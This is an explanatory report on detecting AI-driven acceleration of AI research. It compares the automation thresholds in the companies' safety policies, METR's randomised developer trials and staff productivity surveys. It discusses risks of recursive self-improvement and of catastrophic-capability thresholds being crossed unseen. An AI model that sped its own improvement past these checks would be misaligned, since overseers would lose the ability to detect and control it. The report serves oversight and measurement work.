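# Detecting when AI speeds up AI research, before an automation threshold is crossed

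## What acceleration means and which thresholds it is measured against

AI research and development, or AI research for short, is the work of developing and improving AI systems by finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and analysing the results. The companies that build the most capable models now give those models a growing share of this work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the practice in July 2025 and reported that companies often use new models internally to advance their research before releasing them publicly.

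If AI speeds up AI research, more capable systems arrive sooner, and those systems may speed up the research again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that sets an automation threshold, which is a level of AI contribution to AI research, or of speed-up from that contribution, that calls for stronger safeguards. People use "acceleration" for several quantities that can change at different times and by different amounts, so whether anyone could tell that a company was close to a threshold depends on which quantity the threshold refers to.

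### From a faster task to a more capable model

AI tools can speed up AI progress by first speeding up individual tasks. Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to write a piece of software but can get it in one hour from a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little help. The uplift is the ratio of the two times, which here is eight.

The engineer's total output rises by less. If tasks of this kind fill half of an eight-hour day, the agent cuts those four hours to half an hour, and the other four stay the same. The day's work then takes four and a half hours, an uplift of about 1.8.

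A laboratory's research progress consists of findings that improve the company's systems, and depends on both their number and quality. Producing a finding requires, among other things, computing time for experiments and a decision about what to try. Findings that hold up go into the next model's training recipe and raise algorithmic efficiency. This is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation) needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when half the compute is enough. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the compute a company actually uses, and models trained with more effective compute are generally more capable.

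Acceleration in the strict sense, the last step in this chain, is a rise in the rate of AI progress itself. A company can record large uplift on tasks for a long time without accelerating. Hiring or buying more hardware can also cause acceleration without any contribution from AI tools. AI-attributable acceleration is the part caused by AI doing research work. More capable models then take on more tasks, creating a feedback loop. Whether this loop could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or compute depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

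### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which it divides into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. Automation can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the research. CSET instead uses the word for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. Under that definition, an AI system that takes over research work without speeding up progress does not count as automation. Chan and colleagues measure the extent of automation separately from its effect on AI progress, so the size of that effect remains an empirical question.

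An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a team's projects each take ten weeks: one to choose a question, four to write the code and five to wait for experiments to run. Half of the projects fail, so a useful finding takes twenty weeks on average.

In one scenario, coding agents take over all the programming and do it almost instantly. AI performs four fifths of what the staff used to do. A project takes six weeks and a finding takes twelve weeks, and the team makes findings about 1.7 times as fast as before.

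In another version, the staff write all the code themselves but first ask a model which ideas will work, and it is always right. AI does almost none of the labour, but the team no longer runs projects that would have failed, so a finding takes ten weeks and the pace doubles. This version has less automation but a larger gain. No real model is this reliable, but the mechanism is plausible. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts.

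Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed separate thresholds for automation and acceleration in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 participants. They define AI agents as automating "most" of a laboratory's research when losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The acceleration threshold is crossed when agents could quickly (within a year, say) improve AI to the point of catastrophic capabilities, with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and the help of only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They add that the two thresholds need not coincide, and that the acceleration threshold may never be crossed if AI turns out not to improve through software alone with few resources.

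### How the companies define their thresholds

Three documents set out the companies' definitions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The definitions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may change because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

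| Company | Threshold | What has to be true | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by substitution | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Capability |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by "dramatic acceleration" | Overall AI capabilities improve, or look set to improve, at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Rate |
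| OpenAI | High | The model has the same effect as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Researcher output |
| OpenAI | Critical, "leading indicator" | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Capability |
| OpenAI | Critical, "lagging indicator" | The model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Rate |
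| Google | ML R&D automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Capability |
| Google | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Use of the model in AI development has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate |

Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if either of its two conditions holds, and OpenAI does the same for its Critical level. Google lists automation and acceleration as separate levels.

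A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, whether or not the company uses it that way. To apply one, an observer needs an account of the work that research staff do, a way to test whether AI can do all of it as well as they do, and an estimate of the cost. The observer doesn't need a record of past progress. Observers could still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, because "any team" in Google's definition could mean every team or at least one, and OpenAI sets no cost limit for its superhuman agent.

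In practice, such tests leave much to judgement. According to its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the capability threshold then in force. An earlier version of the policy had described the lower of its two AI research thresholds as full automation of entry-level research work. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

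OpenAI's High level measures an earlier step, how much researchers get done with AI compared with their own output in 2024. An observer therefore has to estimate uplift across a whole research staff. A company could reach this level with no visible change in how fast its models improve.

A threshold on the rate of progress requires a unit of progress, a baseline, a period over which the faster pace must last, and a way to determine what caused the speedup.

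Anthropic defines the unit most explicitly. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. It added this clarification in April 2026 because its previous wording could have meant either kind of doubling. On Anthropic's figures, if compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. A laboratory that only doubled its pace of algorithmic progress would increase its effective compute 27-fold (9 from algorithms × 3 from compute), or a year and a half of normal progress in a year.

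The baselines also differ. Anthropic requires double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations. OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline. Google refers to "historical rates" without giving years or a multiple.

The hardest part is determining whether AI caused the speedup. Anthropic asks whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Answering this requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. The company's July 2026 revision addressed a hypothetical case in which slower growth in computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools exactly made up the loss. In that case, AI has doubled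 the pace compared with a world without those tools, but a chart of model capabilities shows a steady trend. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, since there could be a strong argument that the steady trend will continue. It concedes that the threshold, which is meant to mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A steady trend in AI progress can hide a large contribution from AI if growth in computing power has slowed. If that growth then recovered, progress could speed up abruptly with no change in the AI systems' capabilities. An observer who had tracked only the trend would have no reason to expect this.

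### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the rate of progress does, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. OpenAI's Critical level includes one of each. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, which would exist before its work led to better models. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means six, the company would already have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace when this condition was met.

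Once the superhuman agent in OpenAI's leading indicator exists, the model has already reached the Critical level, so advance notice has to come from an earlier signal. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability levels to catch a model that might reach one of those levels before the next scheduled assessment. For AI research, it may also draw on its record of speeding up its own work, on the grounds that outside groups are unlikely to try harder at this than Google does. Anthropic's acceleration condition can also apply early, because the company counts a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, whereas OpenAI's and Google's rate conditions describe a speed-up that has already happened.

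Chan and colleagues class capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research. But a finding that models cannot yet do everything is evidence against a large acceleration only if full automation has to come first.

### Acceleration before full automation

In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, questioned that order of events in a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR objected that this argument overlooked the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before full automation, which could add to the same danger. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

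The imaginary team with the ten-week projects shows how this could happen. Suppose AI does all of the execution, which means writing the code and designing, running and analysing the experiments. People still set the direction, spending one week choosing each question. If the AI also designs leaner experiments that take two weeks instead of five, a project takes three weeks and the team works more than three times as fast. If algorithmic efficiency grows in step with the team's findings, that speedup would be enough to double the overall rate of progress under Anthropic's example figures. Neither Anthropic's substitution condition nor Google's automation level would be met, because people would still do an essential part of the work.

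The order reverses if the experiments still need five weeks. AI could then take over the choice of questions as well, leaving no human work, and projects would still take half as long as they used to. The laboratory would be fully automated but would fall short of Anthropic's doubling. So METR's point does not establish that acceleration will come first, only that "AI cannot yet replace the researchers" is weak evidence about the rate.

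Experts disagree about which of these pictures is more accurate. Chan and colleagues think that limits on compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen any acceleration, though they find at least some speed-up plausible. Participants in CSET's workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off, even if companies kept using more AI in their research. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reaching their acceleration threshold may require more capable AI than automating most research does. That is compatible with METR's argument, since automating most of the work is far from automating all of it, and the acceleration could begin between the two.

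The same caution applies to company statements. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. Because the statement is about full autonomy, it could be true even if AI did most of the research work and progress was speeding up.

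The important period for detection is before any threshold applies, when AI is doing more and more of the execution but people still set the direction. Full automation may arrive only after the whole acceleration has happened, and a sustained change in the rate of progress becomes apparent only after months of faster progress. METR recommended that Anthropic report additional kinds of evidence that could serve as earlier indicators. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

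## Randomised trials of how fast people work with AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is by experiment. Researchers collect a set of tasks, randomly choose the ones for which people are allowed to use AI, and compare the times. Ordinary work records are harder to interpret because people choose when to use AI. If AI-assisted tasks take less time on average, people may be using AI for the easier ones. Random assignment removes that explanation because an easy task is equally likely to be in either group.

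METR has run two randomised trials with open-source developers. The first produced a usable estimate of how the AI tools of early 2025 affected developers' speed. The second began in August 2025. When METR reported the results in February 2026, it considered them unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI.

### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and a typical project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

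Each developer began by listing real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, put together 19 items from a backlog of bug reports, feature requests and missing tests. Developers then forecast how long each item would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip assigned each item to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". On AI-allowed items, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could not use generative AI on the other items. They reported how long each item took, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

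Developers wrote the list of tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Several earlier studies measured output instead, such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). These counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since developers may write longer code with AI or split one change into several. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the AI-allowed tasks but took longer to finish them.

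Becker and colleagues define the effect as a percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI. The estimate was +19% across 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed tasks, so AI slowed these developers down. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts.

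The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by an average of 24%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%. After the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by an average of 20%, but the measured result was a 19% increase.

METR considers this gap between belief and measurement better supported than the slowdown itself. One end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, but the whole interval is far from what developers believed. METR also thought the gap more likely than the 19% figure to appear in other settings. The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is a reason for caution about surveys of self-reported uplift.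 When Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the researchers, about the cause in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush replied that the question was "one that our work does not fully speak to".

AI slowed developers down even though they could choose not to use it on the AI-allowed tasks. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led developers to keep using it when it didn't help. They also found evidence for four other causes. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were so large that the tools worked less well on them. Much of what a programmer needed to know was not written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking or cleaning up the output. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

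Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. By late 2026, their result is a historical baseline for one group of people using tools several generations old.

### The follow-up

METR began the second trial to see how the effect changed as the tools improved. It used the same basic design with a larger group of 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (collections of project code). Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in a post titled *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

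| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The last column converts time into speed. A developer who needs 82% as much time works about 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82).

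The post reports the second result as a "speedup of -18%", which is confusing because a negative speed-up would normally mean a slowdown. Some summaries reverse the sign and report a speed-up of 18%. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, even though METR had said that the data were too compromised to give a reliable result.

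Both follow-up intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI may have made no difference to either group. The change from +19% to −18% is also a poor measure of how much the tools improved, because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may differ from the six who didn't.

METR (2026) still thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In its progress report for the same month, METR put it more strongly, writing that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", meaning that developers finish their work faster. The raw figures don't establish this, because the conclusion depends on how much missing people and tasks lowered the estimates.

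### Who and what stayed out of the trial

A selection effect is a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Becker and colleagues had already listed one as a possible problem in the first trial, because developers who rely heavily on AI might be less likely to take part, but they couldn't tell whether it had affected the result. The problem became much more apparent as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025.

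Anyone who joined the second trial could expect to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers said they would not want to. One who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse to join, so the trial was missing many of the people AI might have helped most.

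METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which did less to make up for the annoyance of working without AI. METR believes the refusals were mainly caused by rising expectations of AI and that the pay cut probably added to them. This makes the two trials harder to compare, since some of the change in who took part came from the pay rather than the tools.

Developers who joined the trial could still withhold tasks, and 30% to 50% told METR they had not submitted some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

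An invented example shows how much this can hide. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand, and withholds every task that AI would cut to 50 minutes or less. The table gives the times in minutes with an earlier set of AI tools and a later, better set.

| | By hand | Earlier tools | Later tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, each | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Three tasks, each | 100 | 95 | 40 |
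| Three tasks, each | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| All ten tasks | 1,000 | 770 | 485 |
| True change in time | | −23% | −52% |
| Trial estimate if every developer withholds | | −5% | −5% |
| Trial estimate if half of developers withhold | | −16% | −41% |

With the earlier tools, the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI saves five minutes. The trial gives an estimate of −5%, although AI would cut the time for the whole list by 23%. Random assignment can't correct this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

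With the later tools, the developer would get through the whole list 2.1 times as fast as by hand, up from 1.3 times with the earlier tools. But only three tasks now reach the trial, and its estimate is still −5%, so someone following the results would see no change. The bias has grown because AI saves more time on the tasks that were already missing, and because more tasks have gone missing.

METR judged that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so its own trial was probably less distorted than this. In the last row of the table, where half of the developers submit everything, the estimate follows the improvement, but the error still grows from about 7 percentage points to about 11.

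### Unfinished tasks and uncounted time

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted when the coin flip assigned those tasks to the no-AI group, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. If people abandon the tasks that would take longest by hand, the no-AI group's average time covers only the quicker ones, and AI looks less useful than it is.

Agents also made time hard to record, because a developer can do unrelated work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks. Recording an hour for each task gives a total of three hours, which is too high. Recording only the minutes spent giving instructions and checking results gives a much lower total, which may be too low because it can leave out time lost in switching between tasks.

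Some developers said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents, or that the quality of their code, tests and documentation differed between the two conditions. In those cases, the times being compared are for different work. METR considered all of these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

### Whether the missing tasks would have shown more uplift

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the real effect. This assumes that the withheld tasks are the ones on which AI saves the most time. But developers decide what to withhold based on how much time they expect AI to save, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

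The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and estimates a 6% speed-up when all developers are pooled. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations seem to have matched real savings to some extent, which supports METR's reading. The evidence is thin because the author chose the one-hour cut-off partly to bring out a larger difference and did not calculate margins of error.

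The author also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest speed-up was 25%. The author then estimated what the overall speed-up might be if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the more favourable cases in the data, and got about 20%. Half is a generous assumption, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, not the share of tasks they held back. Even so, 20% is not an upper limit, because the calculation uses only tasks that developers submitted. A withheld task that AI would have cut from 20 hours to two would be a 90% saving, far above these averages. The author warns that no such method can truly correct for missing observations.

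### Other ways to run a trial

METR has proposed several changes to the design, including short, intensive trials, possibly at higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months might give it up for a few days. METR expects this to improve compliance, which would reduce both refusals and unfinished tasks. But a few days leave little time for larger pieces of work. Also, as agents become routine, developers who have written little code by hand for a year may be slow when they go back to it, which would make AI look more useful than it would if they had kept in practice.

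Another option is to give everyone the same task. Participants then can't withhold tasks, and they all work towards the same result, but the measured speedup depends on the task chosen. In an early trial of this kind, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues objected that the task was unlike most software development and probably resembled much of what the model had seen in training.

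METR has since tried a fixed task that is closer to AI research. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

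Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so it avoids the main cause of the refusals. But the 1.8 figure measures the advantage of one model over another, not the uplift over unaided work. This may be acceptable for early detection, because METR could repeat the comparison with each new model to see whether the gain from one release to the next was growing. However, speeding up a script is a narrow task with a clear score, and progress on it may be a poor guide to progress on work such as choosing what to investigate. METR also published the pilot as an unpolished note, with less review than its research posts.

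METR's third design would randomise developers instead of tasks, so each person would use AI for every task or for none. This reduces the incentive to hold back particular tasks, because tasks are no longer assigned individually. But it would make refusals more common, since half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. It also needs more people, because differences in skill between the two groups blur the result. In METR's two trials, most developers did some tasks with AI and some without, so each person's times could be compared with their own. If 57 developers were split into two groups and their average times had a standard deviation of 50% of the mean, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 26% between the groups. Such a trial would miss a modest uplift, though it could probably detect a halving of task times.

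One trial of AI tools covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the average gain was 26%, concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The trial measured gains by counting pull requests, which can rise without more work getting done, and it tested tools weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

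In February 2026, METR also published an analysis that needed no control group. It used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code and aimed to put an upper bound on their productivity gain. Such a bound and a trial that errs on the low side could together give a range for the real uplift if both covered the same people. METR's trials covered open-source developers instead of its own staff, so these results can't be combined this way.

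### Trials inside AI companies

The automation thresholds concern researchers at AI companies, who may have access to stronger models than the public does and whose work differs from maintaining open-source software. Two accounts of AI use at these companies from late 2026 draw mainly on evidence other than randomised trials. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the success rates of agents on research tasks, spending on agents and a staff survey. This evidence is closer to the work the thresholds concern, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what the same people would have achieved without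 AI.

An AI company decides who gets a new internal model and when, so it could run a trial that outsiders cannot, giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a few weeks before the others. Everyone would keep the older tools, and teams would be less able to opt out than volunteers are. The company could have the result before the model's public release. The trial would still measure how fast people finish tasks, which may not match the pace of research. Teams also share code and findings, so those without the new model would gain from the work of those who had it, and the trial would understate the model's benefit.

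Withholding AI completely would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company than delaying a new model by a few weeks. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are stated preferences and may exaggerate the value of the tools, but a company whose researchers feel this way is unlikely to take agents away from half of them for the sake of a measurement.

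## Surveys of how much faster staff think they work

Survey respondents estimate how much they would have done without AI in a recent period, such as the last month. Their estimated uplift is what they actually did divided by that estimate. Unlike a trial, a survey doesn't require people to work without AI, and people willing to do that are getting harder to find.

Surveys are cheap, and a company can use one to ask staff about a model that outsiders have never used. But respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they have relied on it. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even after timing their own tasks with and without it.

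### One week, three truthful answers

"More productive" can refer to speed, output or value. Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, output means the amount of finished work, and value means how much that work matters to the team.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, would finish four analyses of ten hours each. With AI, an analysis takes five hours, so she finishes six in 30 hours and spends the other ten on an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken 100 hours by hand. The two extra analyses address less important questions. Compared with one of the original four analyses, each extra analysis is worth half as much and the dashboard is worth a fifth as much.

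| What the question is about | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: time this week's work would have taken without AI | 160 hours ÷ 40 hours | 4 |
| Output: number of analyses finished | 6 ÷ 4 | 1.5 |
| Value: worth of the week's work, in original analyses | 5.2 ÷ 4 | 1.3 |

All three answers are true. Her answer about speed is the largest, mainly because of the dashboard, which she built only because AI let her do it quickly. She could also have reported a speed uplift of 2, because the four analyses she would have done anyway now take 20 hours instead of 40.

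The value of someone's work can also rise more than their speed does, if AI lets them do important work they could not do before.

Company surveys have often asked about time or quantity. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire, asked about time spent and volume of output, and one of the answers to its overall productivity question was "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Because an automation threshold concerns research progress, the value of the work is more relevant than time or quantity, but it is also the hardest of the three to estimate.

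### METR's survey of technical workers

METR (2026) ran a survey from February to April 2026 that was designed to distinguish speed from value. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

One question was about speed. Three others were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Respondents estimated:

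- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answer for speed was 3x. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The answers about months and fractions should roughly agree, because someone who would have needed two months without AI would have produced about half the value in one. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. The same people were describing the same work, so some of the range from 1.4x to 2x comes from the wording of the questions. The gap between speed and value was also smaller than METR expected, possibly because people think about speed even when asked about value.

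The respondents may not be typical of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavy users were also more likely to answer, selection made the survey's estimate too high. Selection probably had the opposite effect in METR's second trial.

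METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation and so gave lower, more accurate answers. They may also have lowered their answers too far, or AI may help less with their work.

Seven respondents answered at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

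The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. That fits with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had an AI model estimate them from employer and location. Employers also receive much of the benefit when their staff do more valuable work, so what workers would pay is a poor measure of that benefit.

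### The fourfold figure at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, asking them to estimate their output with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, as a multiple of what they would have produced without any AI models. They counted only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The answers varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x, according to the model's system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks).

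The wording excludes projects that staff took on only because AI made them easy, but it doesn't account for whether the extra output was as valuable as the rest. The researcher in the example would truthfully answer 1.5 if she treated the dashboard as a separate project.

Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. The 4x figure isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.4x to 2x, which came from different people, mostly using different tools and answering different questions.

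Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the system card for leaving out the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later published more about its method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

The post's author prefers a measure called serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster every employee would have to be at everything, including meetings and thinking, for a company to be as productive without AI as it is with AI. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times its current headcount the company would need instead. METR's question about copies applies a similar idea to one person. The Redwood Research author considers a given multiple of headcount much less useful than the same multiple of speed.

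The author guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. The author also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

If 1.55x is right, the 4x from Anthropic's poll overestimates serial labour acceleration by a factor of about 2.6. Some of this gap may come from differing definitions, since a person can produce four times as much on some projects without being four times as fast at everything. Developers in METR's first trial overstated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the 4x by that gives about 2.7x. Nobody has measured which correction is right for Anthropic's researchers.

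### Whether a model could replace a researcher

Anthropic has also surveyed staff about whether a model had reached a threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, it asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It asked them to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

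Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer above the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

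Even without that mistake, METR thought the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low, because the lowest answer option was "under 50%". An employee who thought the model had a 1% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it had a 45% chance. METR rated this a significant problem and recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

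METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given the results of its own trials. It was especially sceptical that they could predict the most anyone could get out of a model when they had hardly used it themselves. METR rated this a significant problem too and asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

METR considered the small sample a minor problem. If one in six research staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely without making that opinion more accurate.

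Another minor problem was the survey's framing, which METR thought could lead employees to understate what the model could do. The title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's policy, and the introduction called the survey one of the "main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording.

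METR raised a similar concern about the follow-up, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The follow-up also covered only these five, so if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 to explain their answers.

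METR expected Anthropic to revise its report to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the scaffolding improvements. METR's updated review drops these two complaints and keeps the rest.

Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It also relied less on the survey. Its main reason for deciding that the model didn't cross the threshold was experience using the model in daily work. Staff reported that the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking results.

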